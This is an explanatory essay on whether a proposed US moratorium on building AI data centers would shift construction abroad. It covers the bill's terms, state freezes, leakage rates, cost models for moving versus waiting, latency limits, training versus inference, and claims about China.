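# Would a US ban on building AI data centers move them abroad?

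## The proposed ban and what leakage means

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI models, along with the power and cooling equipment those chips need. Data centers of all kinds used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that Lightman cites in *Data center battles started in the states. Now it's at Congress*. The laboratory predicted that this share could double or triple by 2028. Residents near new sites complain of rising power bills, water use and noise. Other critics mainly want to slow the development of AI itself.

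In 2026 both groups found a shared demand in Congress, a national moratorium that would halt construction until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. A common reply is that the companies would build in Canada, the Gulf states, Latin America or Asia instead, a displacement economists call leakage. How much leakage a ban would cause depends first on what it would forbid and for how long.

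### What the bill would stop

The main proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, as her office announced in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The two sponsors want lower electricity bills, but Sanders' office also presented the bill as a way to slow the development of AI until democratic government catches up, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

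The ban can cover a site because of its use or its hardware. The use test covers any site where a company develops or operates AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The hardware test covers any site with a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts if it also has dense racks or liquid cooling. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and it counts as dense if the site can supply it with 20 kilowatts or more. AI chips use a lot of power in a small space and produce a lot of heat, so dense racks and liquid cooling are fairly good signs of an AI site, whatever its owner calls it. Adjacent sites under common control count as one, so a developer could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into small buildings.

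Under the bill, "construction or upgrading" may not "commence or proceed" at any covered site. Work on a half-finished campus would have to stop, because the bill contains no exemption for projects under way. The ban on upgrading may also cover replacing old chips with new ones in a finished data center, since the bill defines a data center to include its equipment and server racks. The bill does not define "upgrading", so a court or an agency would probably have to decide whether replacing chips counts. If it does, US sites would run on aging hardware for as long as the moratorium lasted. The bill does not shut down working data centers or stop companies from training new models in them.

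There is no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more further laws that ensure all of the following:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, with policies to prevent job displacement;
- new data centers raise nobody's utility bills, do no environmental harm, take no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities around them can refuse them.

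One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. To meet these terms, Congress would have to write most of a national AI policy, which it has not managed so far. A developer facing a twelve-month pause has good reason to keep the land and wait, but a pause with no visible end gives more reason to look at sites abroad. The drafters foresaw some of this, and another section of the U.S. Senate bill would bar exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

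### Where matters stand in December 2026

No national moratorium is in force, but some states have acted. In July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a one-year freeze on data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. It was the first full statewide moratorium, according to a list that CNA published that month. The state's environmental agency will issue no new discretionary permits while officials write standards. Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month moratorium with a 20-megawatt threshold, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it lacked an exception for one project in the town of Jay.

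Texas matters more for the total. It has paused approvals, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged to continue the pause until lawmakers adopt new protections, according to Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). The article is partisan and opposes the pauses, but it quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states where Democrats are likely to tighten restrictions hold roughly 45% of planned US capacity, and Texas alone about 25%. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that New Mexico Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large projects by executive order on her first day, and that legislators are weighing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months.

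A developer blocked by a state freeze in New York can try Ohio or Virginia, with the same currency, the same federal law and often the same contractors. Under a national ban, the nearest open site would be in another country. State freezes also reduce the number of projects a national ban would stop, since some, such as any that Texas has already stopped, would not be going ahead anyway.

Most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium when the sponsors introduced the Senate bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary that it would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Then, on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her version, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national halt. Siegel's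 *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (2026) described him as the most powerful congressional Democrat on energy policy to take that position. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) quoted Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, calling a moratorium "not a position that I've articulated at this moment."

In the November midterms, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Data centers featured in 41 ballot measures across 10 states. Voters backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one of them (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026).

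A week after the vote, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His version has a much narrower purpose. It would last until Congress guarantees that data centers cause no electricity rate increases, a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner in a report that VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page reproduces. That condition is unrelated to AI safety, and Congress could meet it with a single law on electricity pricing. On November 17, a group of House Democrats and members-elect stood outside the Capitol and urged passage of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee.

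A ban still looks unlikely to pass in the next two years. The present bill lapses when the new Congress begins on January 3, so its sponsors must reintroduce it. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats hold, and not all Democrats support a ban. President Trump, whose administration has pushed the build-out, would probably veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

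Wanting data centers to cover their costs is also different from wanting to halt their construction. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), warned against confusing a coalition for accountability with one for a national halt. The legislative record supports his distinction. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have state regulators consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, passed the House 417 to 3 in September. Senate Democrats then blocked it, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Their leader, Chuck Schumer, had called it "toothless", so their opposition is evidence that they want stricter cost rules, but is little evidence that they support a freeze.

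The latest plans point the same way. On December 1 Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat on Pallone's committee, described a "mega data center bill" for the next Congress. It would deal with electricity costs, water and secrecy agreements (Saxena, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, 2026). A permitting bill that has already passed the Senate would make data centers easier to build, according to *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, by the environmental group NRDC.

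### Leakage and the leakage rate

Leakage is activity that a rule stops in one place and that appears elsewhere because of the rule. The term is best known from climate policy, where carbon leakage means a rise in emissions abroad caused by climate policy at home. Applied to data centers, the leakage rate is a simple fraction:

leakage rate = additional capacity abroad ÷ capacity stopped at home

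Additional capacity means data-center capacity abroad that nobody would have built without the US restriction. If a ban stops 10 gigawatts of construction in the United States and developers build 3 additional gigawatts abroad, the leakage rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, and the world ends up with 7 gigawatts less than it would have had. With 0% leakage, the world would have 10 gigawatts less, while with 100% leakage the ban would not change total capacity.

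Leakage is hard to measure because it includes only construction that happens abroad because of the ban, and many countries were building data centers before anyone proposed one. Suppose a ban blocks 10 gigawatts of US construction, and over the next two years companies announce 8 gigawatts of new projects abroad. If 5 of those 8 gigawatts would have gone ahead anyway, leakage is at most 30% of the blocked construction, not 80%. It is lower still if some of the remaining 3 gigawatts are never built.

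If Chinese companies build the data centers they had already planned while the ban is in place, the US position relative to China weakens, which is Fetterman's worry. But only the capacity China adds in response to the ban would count as leakage.

Leakage can also be missed when it occurs at an older project. If a campus that a foreign government planned years ago doubles in size because an American company lost its site in Texas, the extra half is leakage. An American project can also move abroad while total capacity in the host country hardly changes, if the company takes over a grid connection that a local company would otherwise have used.

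Every leakage rate is an estimate because it depends on what would have happened without the ban, which nobody can observe. Earlier plans and pre-ban growth rates help estimate this. Press releases that credit or blame the ban are weaker evidence, because developers and host governments both have reasons to exaggerate.

The leakage rate also depends on when it is measured. Large sites take time to permit, power and build, so a ban might show almost no leakage after one year and a good deal after five. If Congress lifts the moratorium in between, some of the missing US capacity will only have been delayed.

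### Training, inference and four different rates

AI companies use data centers for two kinds of work. The first, training, produces a model. Computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other material and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. A large training run can use many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Frontier training means training the most capable models of the day.

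Inference is the use of a finished model, which a data center runs each time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives a software agent a task. One request takes little computation, but a popular service handles requests around the clock. The distinction between training and inference has become less sharp because companies now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which requires running them many times.

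A training run needs closely connected chips, but it can happen far from any customer because the company can copy the weights elsewhere afterward. Inference can be spread over many sites, though some services benefit from being near their users.

A single leakage rate cannot settle the argument about a ban, partly because construction, frontier training, emissions and AI risk can each leak at a different rate.

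**Construction** is the easiest to count. In the example it leaks at 30%.

Frontier training uses only part of the world's AI compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, including compute for inference (running its models). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world total, although the post warns that this could change significantly within a few years.

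Suppose that 2 of the 10 blocked gigawatts were meant for frontier training. If the laboratories take 2 of the 3 gigawatts built abroad, leakage is 100% for frontier training but 30% for construction overall. Or they might simply outbid other customers for existing US data centers. The ban would then not stop any frontier training in the United States, so none would move abroad or slow down.

If data centers run the same hours in both places, the emissions leakage rate equals the construction leakage rate multiplied by the ratio of the foreign grid's carbon intensity to the domestic grid's. For example, suppose the 10 blocked gigawatts would have run all year on a US grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, producing about 35 million tonnes. The 3 gigawatts built abroad, running all year on a grid that emits 800 grams, would produce about 21 million tonnes. The emissions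 leakage rate would then be 60%, twice the 30% rate for construction. If the foreign grid emitted 200 grams, the rate would be 15%.

**AI risk** has no such unit, because a dangerous model can do harm in countries that host none of its hardware, whereas noise and water use stay near the building. Even if a ban stopped nine-tenths of construction, much of the danger its sponsors hope to postpone could remain if one frontier laboratory trained its next system overseas. The outcome would also depend on who supervises the work in the host country and how well the operator guards the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model.

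### The US share of the world's AI compute

How much activity could leak depends on how much is already in the United States. The best public figures come from Epoch AI's chip-import explorer, released in October 2026, which uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Based on these estimates, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

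The press figure of 78% for new additions comes from the same source. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the US share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The overall 72% measures chips delivered since 2022, not chips running today, and a count built on trade records will miss chips that cross a border unrecorded. An older Epoch AI dataset of known AI chip clusters gives a similar US share for May 2025, with about three-quarters of the computing performance in the United States and 15% in China.

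For a construction ban, the US share of new computing power matters more than its share of existing computing power, because new chips quickly come to make up most of the total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At a steady rate of growth, the chips sold in the latest twelve months make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Even if every existing US data center kept running, a freeze that also covered upgrades would leave most of the world's computing power outside the country within a year or two.

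Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The decision to wait or move would lie largely with these hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large data centers.

The 78% share also implies how much faster other countries would have to build at each leakage rate. Of every 100 units of new AI compute in early 2026, 78 went to the United States and 22 to the rest of the world. In the extreme case, where a ban blocks all 78, a leakage rate of 30% would move about 23 units abroad, and the rest of the world would have to install AI compute at roughly twice its present pace. At 100%, it would have to install about four and a half times as much as it does now.

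## The view that data centers would move abroad and defeat the ban

President Trump has predicted several times that companies will build data centers abroad if Americans turn them away. On September 29, 2026, after a White House lunch with AI executives described in The Business Times' *Trump reaffirms support for data centres after talks with AI executives* (2026), he warned that if Americans weren't smart, companies would build in other countries and those countries would make a fortune. He gave Finland as an example, according to Infobae's *Trump exige retener los centros de datos en EEUU* (2026). In November he threatened to tax American companies that build abroad. He also called the foreign production of advanced chips "very destructive to our country", according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

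Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders' worries about AI but makes a similar prediction in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She argues that controls on nuclear weapons work fairly well because a weapons program requires rare materials. A data center requires land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the most advanced chips are easy to withhold. She expects companies to build in friendlier places with weaker environmental standards, and the United States would also lose the leverage it has over sites on its own soil. The New Republic's *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* names Latin America as a possible destination because it has cheap land, renewable electricity and new governments that favor deregulation.

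Neither Trump nor Purser gives a leakage rate, and Purser allows that a ban might slow construction somewhat.

### An older fear of offshoring

Members of Congress worried about losing AI infrastructure months before Sanders first called for a freeze in December 2025. In May 2025, Senate Democrats (2025) protested deals to sell AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which they said risked "offshoring American technology and jobs". In July, Senators Warren and Rounds (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat and a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state that foreign subsidies were tempting companies to put more and more of their AI hardware abroad.

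The two senators feared that AI training would move abroad, as much of chip production had. By their figures, the US share of world chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12%. They also cited solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which they said Americans invented and now buy from China.

Warren and Rounds proposed export controls as the remedy. The Commerce Department was due to replace the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on AI chip exports. They wanted the new rule to keep the incentives for companies to hold most of their frontier-training hardware in the United States, and to set strict security requirements for data centers overseas. They did not ask for easier data center construction at home. The House China Select Committee went further and recommended that all frontier training take place in the United States.

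If Warren and Rounds were right, companies were eager to build abroad even when they were free to build in the US, and a ban would give them another reason to go. But the semiconductor comparison suggests that they would move slowly. The US share of chip production fell over more than three decades, and a country can lose share in a growing market even if no factory moves. A large move within a few years of a ban is likely only if developers have a reason to hurry.

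### Why a developer might move rather than wait

Under a ban on US construction, demand for computing power would continue and factories would keep making chips. Chips that could no longer go to new US data centers could be sold to buyers with powered data centers abroad, as long as the US government allowed the export.

Those chips cost about the same wherever a data center is built, and they account for most of its cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the upfront cost of an AI data center. Construction, cooling and electrical systems, whose prices differ more between countries, make up the other 20%. Electricity is also a small expense, generally less than 10% of a site's annual revenue at US prices and less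 than 5% under the study's main assumptions.

Delay costs much more. A 100-megawatt site full of recent Nvidia chips could bring in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, but it earns nothing while it is unfinished. An AI laboratory waiting to use the site also loses time while its rivals train better models. A developer can therefore accept more expensive electricity, or the trouble of working in a foreign country, to get capacity sooner. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that any site able to power its chips would find customers, "whatever the power costs".

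The ban itself would make building data centers abroad more profitable. With less construction in the United States, computing power would become scarcer and its price would probably rise, so a company with a finished site in Canada could charge customers more.

### The sum for a one-gigawatt site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. They estimated its value in the United States, without any delay, at roughly $10 billion, counting all future income minus costs in today's money. They note that most costs grow in proportion to the amount of computing hardware, so multiplying their figures by ten gives a rough estimate for a one-gigawatt site, about $100 billion in the United States.

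| Choice for a one-gigawatt site | Value compared with building in the US at once |
|---|---|
| Wait one year in the US | −$5.4 billion |
| Wait 18 months in the US | −$8.8 billion |
| Build at once where electricity costs twice the US price | −$4.4 billion |
| The same, without tax breaks like those US states offer | −$7.8 billion |
| Build in the UAE, ignoring the war with Iran | +$3.5 billion |
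| Build in the UAE after a short war | −$1.7 billion |
| Build in the UAE during a prolonged war | −$7.8 billion |

If a ban lasts one year, a developer who goes abroad and pays double for electricity ends up about $1 billion ahead of one who waits. If the developer who moves also loses tax breaks of the kind US states offer, the one who waits ends up about $2.4 billion ahead. If the ban lasts 18 months, the one who moves ends up about $1 billion ahead, even without the tax breaks.

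The doubled electricity price is only an illustration, but the study's country rankings support the same conclusion. The UAE ranks first and the United States second, followed by Finland, Canada and India. A one-year delay in the United States would put it behind all four. The penalty for building in Finland, Canada or India must therefore be less than $5.4 billion per gigawatt. Germany ranks much lower, mainly because a project there takes about 42 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 22 in the UAE. The two war scenarios add delays of six months and a year in the UAE, along with higher shipping and insurance costs.

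These results depend on the following assumptions:

- A hyperscaler builds on a new site, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips and pays from its own cash.
- The site runs for twelve years and the owner replaces the chips every four, with each generation about as profitable as the last. At the end the site is worth eight times its average annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization.
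- An hour on a GB200 chip rents for $10 at first and for less as newer chips arrive. The chips are busy 70% of the time.
- Money earned a year later is worth about 6% less, after inflation.
- Each result is the average of two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on gas generators. Either way it takes a year to go from first operation to full capacity.
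- Customers pay the same for computing power in every country.
- For the one-gigawatt version, all costs and income grow exactly tenfold, and the losses from electricity and taxes simply add up. The developer also has an approved site abroad and permission to send chips there.

The 6% rate accounts for nearly all of the cost of delay. Delaying income by one year at that rate cuts its value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, close to the study's figure of roughly 5.5%. A three-year delay would cut the value by 1 − 1/1.06³, about 16%, or $16 billion for a one-gigawatt site. Any head start over rivals that an AI laboratory lost by waiting would add to this cost.

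The assumption that a company already has an approved site abroad matters most for a short ban. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count time from when a project has its main permits and a source of power, so they leave out the search for land and the early planning. A company with a site ready in Ohio and nothing in Finland would have to start from the beginning there. If that took a year, a one-year ban would give it no financial reason to move to Finland, Canada or India, though the UAE would still be attractive if it were at peace.

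A long ban could make moving abroad more profitable than waiting. A developer who expected to wait three years could spend a year finding a foreign site, pay double for electricity, give up the tax breaks and still end up nearly $3 billion better off than by waiting. Because the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no end date, many developers would have to plan for a wait that long.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that a data center would earn the same revenue abroad. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of a data center. If customers paid 5% less for computing power abroad, because of slower connections or doubts about the host government, the developer would lose roughly $8.5 billion per gigawatt, which is more than a one-year delay would cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Google's and Amazon's prices for an older type of chip in January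 2026 were within a 10% band in most of the countries. This supports the ranking of very different countries, but a price difference well inside that band could reverse the choice between moving and waiting one year.

Host governments can also use incentives to attract data centers. India has announced a tax holiday for foreign-owned AI data centers. The study excludes it because the details weren't settled, but in an optimistic case it could make India a more attractive location than the United States even without a ban.

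All this applies to a single site. If fifty developers asked for power in Finland at once, most would wait far longer than the time assumed in the model.

### Why a national ban could push more abroad than state bans

When Texas paused approvals in August, Trump called the pause a mistake because "there are other communities that want it" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to a state freeze. After the midterms, Sunnucks interviewed people in the industry for *Data center diaspora* about where blocked projects would go. Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise expected them to try more welcoming states, federal land or campuses with their own power supply before leaving the country. Some developers were already talking about expanding their existing campuses.

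A national ban would close all of these routes at once. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that state freezes block 10 gigawatts of projects, and developers move 8 gigawatts to other states, build 1 gigawatt abroad and cancel 1 gigawatt. Under a national ban, the 8 gigawatts could not move to other states. If developers built half of that abroad and canceled the other half, 5 gigawatts would leave the United States instead of 1.

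An even split may be too high an estimate, since companies that chose another state may have had good reasons to stay in the US. Kazanov thinks that systems that serve American users would have to stay near them, while training could more easily move to Malaysia, India, Canada or Mexico. Arnold Platz, who runs an AI recycling company in Hungary, called the likely movement "diversification, not an exodus". But both men were talking about a country where some states still allowed construction, so their predictions don't show that the outflow under a national ban would be modest.

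### Whether China would overtake the United States

Many opponents instead predict that a ban would let China take the lead in AI. "A moratorium is China First," Fetterman wrote in a post that Fox News reproduced. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the proposal "idiocy" and said it would give adversaries such as China an advantage, according to Deseret News (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested renaming the proposal the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act" in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026).

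Each of these objections could hold even if no data center moved. Trump combined the two predictions on November 20, when he said he would not let data centers go to other countries because "China will take all of them" (AP, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

The economist Daniel Lacalle makes the case about China in more detail, in an article that Freedom Bunker carried after the midterms. He accepts that the United States is far ahead but argues that how fast a country adds computing power matters more than how much it already has. He writes that a 100-megawatt data center takes less than 12 months to build in China and about 24 months in the United States. He expects that countries unable to get American computing power in time will buy it from China, and that Chinese technical standards and political influence will come with it.

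Lacalle also predicts that the infrastructure would go up "somewhere else", under a regime that does not care about American values. If he means China, he weakens this prediction by writing that China's main constraint is its access to advanced chips, which US export controls restrict. Under those controls, an American company could not easily send chips meant for a Texas data center to one near Shanghai, and a Chinese company could not simply buy them instead.

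The two predictions partly conflict. If American companies rebuilt everything in Canada and the Gulf, they would have as much computing power as before, apart from the delay, and China would gain little on them. China would gain most if the companies cancelled their projects instead of moving them. A critic who expects both high leakage and a large Chinese gain therefore needs to explain why a data center's location matters as well as its ownership.

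Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that host data centers to gain influence over how people develop and use AI, and they count the Gulf states, along with China, as authoritarian competitors. On that view, an American-owned campus in Abu Dhabi would still be a partial loss for the United States, though it would not put China ahead.

How quickly China could catch up depends on its chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that, of the AI compute supplied since 2022, the United States has about seven times as much as China. Lacalle cites a Chinese ministry's report that the country's AI computing capacity grew 146% in a year. If China kept up that pace while the US total stayed the same and nothing moved abroad, China would close the gap in a little over two years. This is close to a worst case. The ministry may not measure capacity as Epoch AI does, and China would need more good chips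 each year to sustain that growth. Anything American companies built abroad would also keep them ahead for longer.

Each prediction needs its own evidence. Showing that American companies would relocate would require signed power contracts, export licenses and delivered chips for foreign projects that they had not already planned. Showing that China would overtake them would require figures on the number and quality of Chinese chips, the computing power that companies from each country control worldwide, and the gap between the two countries' best models. New buildings in China would prove little by themselves, because no US ban was in force when Lacalle cited a forecast that Chinese data-center capacity would grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 60 by 2030.

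## The view that most construction would stop, not move

The bill's sponsors and the advocacy groups behind them don't seem to have published an estimate of how much construction would move abroad, or a detailed argument that little would. The best arguments that little would move come from people in the industry and from what data centers need to run.

### What supporters have said

The sponsors' closest reply is the bill's export ban, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says will "stop a global race" to build dangerous AI. The ban is meant to prevent relocation, and the sponsors would have less need for it if they expected companies to stay. In VTDigger's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data center production* (2026), Sanders blamed Congress's inaction on more than $150 million in political spending. That may explain the votes, but it doesn't answer Senator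 Warner's objection about China. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, released in May, Sanders called for progress toward a US-Chinese treaty against superintelligence.

Other supporters question whether the race is worth winning. Jackson (2026) interviewed Mitch Jones of the environmental group Food & Water Watch in *Is It Worth Running a Race*. The headline describes the prize as "Some Dystopian Future".

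Most supporters of a ban argue that data centers do harm inside the United States. Food & Water Watch's *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026) announced a study of the industry's hazards, and the group wrote to Congress about threats to Americans' water, climate and economic security. In July Ocasio-Cortez told a House committee about polluted water, cancer and cracked foundations, in remarks published as *If Anyone Wants to Live Right Next to One of These* (2026). For people with these worries, relocation would not defeat the ban, because a campus that moves from Georgia to Malaysia stops using Georgia's water. They therefore have little reason to argue that construction would stop rather than move.

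The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, discusses displacement only between American districts. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected people who breathe the same air as Memphis residents. The institute concludes that the freeze should be national. Critics could use the same example to predict that a national freeze would lead some developers to leave the country, although moving abroad is much harder than moving a few miles.

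### Projects that nobody would have built

Some blocked projects would not reappear abroad because they were never going to be built. In *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*, Garofalo and Adelson call the industry's statements about how many data centers it needs "likely overblown". *Resolved*, an essay for students debating a moratorium, gives some evidence for this, although it expects most large data centers to relocate. A former Google engineer estimates that speculative requests for grid connections outnumber real data centers by five or ten to one, partly because developers take the same project to several utilities. In Australia, a study paid for by Amazon's cloud division found that about six of every seven megawatts in the connection queue were for phantom projects. One engineer's estimate and one Australian study are not enough to establish a reliable US figure.

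But the US pipeline looks too large for all of it to be built. Stanislav Kazanov, the software executive whom Sunnucks interviewed, cited a count of 633 gigawatts of new AI data-center capacity. That is roughly thirty times the average power used by all US data centers in 2023, which was about 20 gigawatts (176 terawatt-hours over the year).

Phantom projects, which would never have been built anyway, make the outflow smaller than headlines suggest, but they don't make the leakage rate low. Suppose a ban blocks 10 gigawatts of announced projects, of which developers would have built only 4, and they build 2 additional gigawatts abroad. The leakage rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%, rather than the 20% you get by dividing by the announced total.

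### "Diversification, not an exodus"

Arnold Platz, who used that phrase, explained it to Sunnucks by saying that "the capital, the chips and the customers" are in the United States. Platz also recommends building in Hungary, where his company is based, so he has an interest in predicting a large move, which makes his restraint somewhat more credible. Thomas Anglero, who runs a Norwegian AI company, went further. He said OpenAI and Anthropic need data centers in the United States to serve the United States, and "there is no way around that." He thinks a site in Europe or Asia "actually hurts them" because of latency, the delay before a reply arrives.

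How much latency matters is mostly a question of physics. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so every 1,000 kilometers between a user and a data center adds at least 10 milliseconds to a round trip. For a user in New York, the straight-line distances give these minimums:

| Data center in | Distance | Minimum round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 500 km | 5 ms |
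| Mexico City | 3,400 km | 34 ms |
| Los Angeles | 3,900 km | 39 ms |
| Helsinki | 6,600 km | 66 ms |
| Abu Dhabi | 11,000 km | 110 ms |
| Mumbai | 12,500 km | 125 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 15,100 km | 151 ms |

Actual delays are often a quarter to a half longer, because cables don't run straight and the equipment along the way takes time.

Even the longest of these delays is small for a chatbot. The user sees the words as the model produces them, so the distance to Abu Dhabi adds about a tenth of a second at the start of an answer that might take six seconds to write. An AI agent that works on files on an American computer may need hundreds of exchanges. At 110 milliseconds each, 200 exchanges add 22 seconds, which hardly matters in a job that takes half an hour.

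Delays matter more in live conversation. People usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns, so an extra 150 milliseconds would make a voice assistant seem slow. Code suggestions that appear while a programmer types need short delays too. Latency is therefore a good reason to keep some inference in North America, but a poor reason to keep it in the United States, since Montreal and Mexico City are both closer to New York than Los Angeles is.

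Anglero's claim is therefore too strong. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) makes the weaker claim that running inference near users can improve performance and reduce bandwidth costs.

### Why training is more mobile than most inference

Training can take place far from a model's users because nobody waits for a reply during the run. The chips have to be close to one another because they constantly exchange partial results, but the training data can arrive before the run starts, and the finished weights are easy to send back. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second would carry from Finland to California in under half an hour.

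The need to keep training hardware close together limits where developers can build. A developer can't easily replace a one-gigawatt campus in Texas with twenty 50-megawatt buildings in twenty countries, because the connections between them would slow training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt data center as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, is easier to divide because copies of the model can attempt the tasks in separate buildings.

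Putting these constraints together gives a rough order, from the work that could leave most easily to the work that could leave least:

| Work | What it needs from a location |
|---|---|
| Jobs with no waiting user, such as sorting documents overnight or generating training data | Power and chips; a modest site will do |
| Frontier training | One very large site, or a few with very fast links, and good protection for the weights |
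| Chatbots and long agent tasks | A delay of no more than a few hundred milliseconds; some customers also have legal limits on where their data can go |
| Live voice and code suggestions | A short delay, which Canada or Mexico could offer many American users |
| Military work and other work with restricted data | Usually a site in the United States, because of law or contract |

Kazanov also expected training to move abroad before inference for American users did. On this view, a ban could push a larger share of frontier training abroad than of construction as a whole, especially if inference becomes most of what data centers do. Brookings cites mixed evidence on whether that is happening. The International Energy Agency judged in 2026 that AI energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", but a 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend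 unclear.

Latency may not keep much new construction in the United States, even for inference. Companies could reserve their existing American data centers for voice assistants and restricted data, and send training and overnight jobs to new sites abroad. They would need new American data centers only once work that has to stay in the country had filled the existing ones, and the sponsors' bill would still forbid building them.

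### Staff, lenders and existing campuses

Being near staff is a weak reason to keep data centers in the US. Researchers in San Francisco already use computers in Texas and Tennessee, and a finished data center employs few people. But building one takes many electricians and power engineers, who may be hard to hire abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the war with Iran may have made hiring them harder in the Gulf.

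For some companies, loans are a bigger obstacle to moving. A developer that borrows often has to secure the money long before the chips arrive, and a delay can force a renegotiation or end the deal. A lender that accepted an Ohio site and its power contract as security wouldn't automatically finance a different site in Finland. Smaller developers might therefore cancel their projects. Hyperscalers that pay with their own cash could move more easily. Brookings notes that Gulf governments' investment funds already invest in AI infrastructure, which makes projects in the Gulf easier to finance.

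Some foreign sites are also dangerous. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf then became nineteen times as expensive, at $5 million for $100 million of coverage. This danger is a reason to avoid building in Abu Dhabi, but not in Canada or Finland.

Existing campuses are probably the main reason companies stay in the United States today. A company that already has land, a substation and a gas line can add another building next to the last one. The bill would forbid this, which would remove most of the advantage of having a campus. Companies could still put new chips in old American buildings, and get more computing from the same electricity, but only if the courts decided that replacing chips doesn't count as "upgrading". In that case, some of the chips that the ban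 kept out of new US buildings would go into old ones instead of going abroad.

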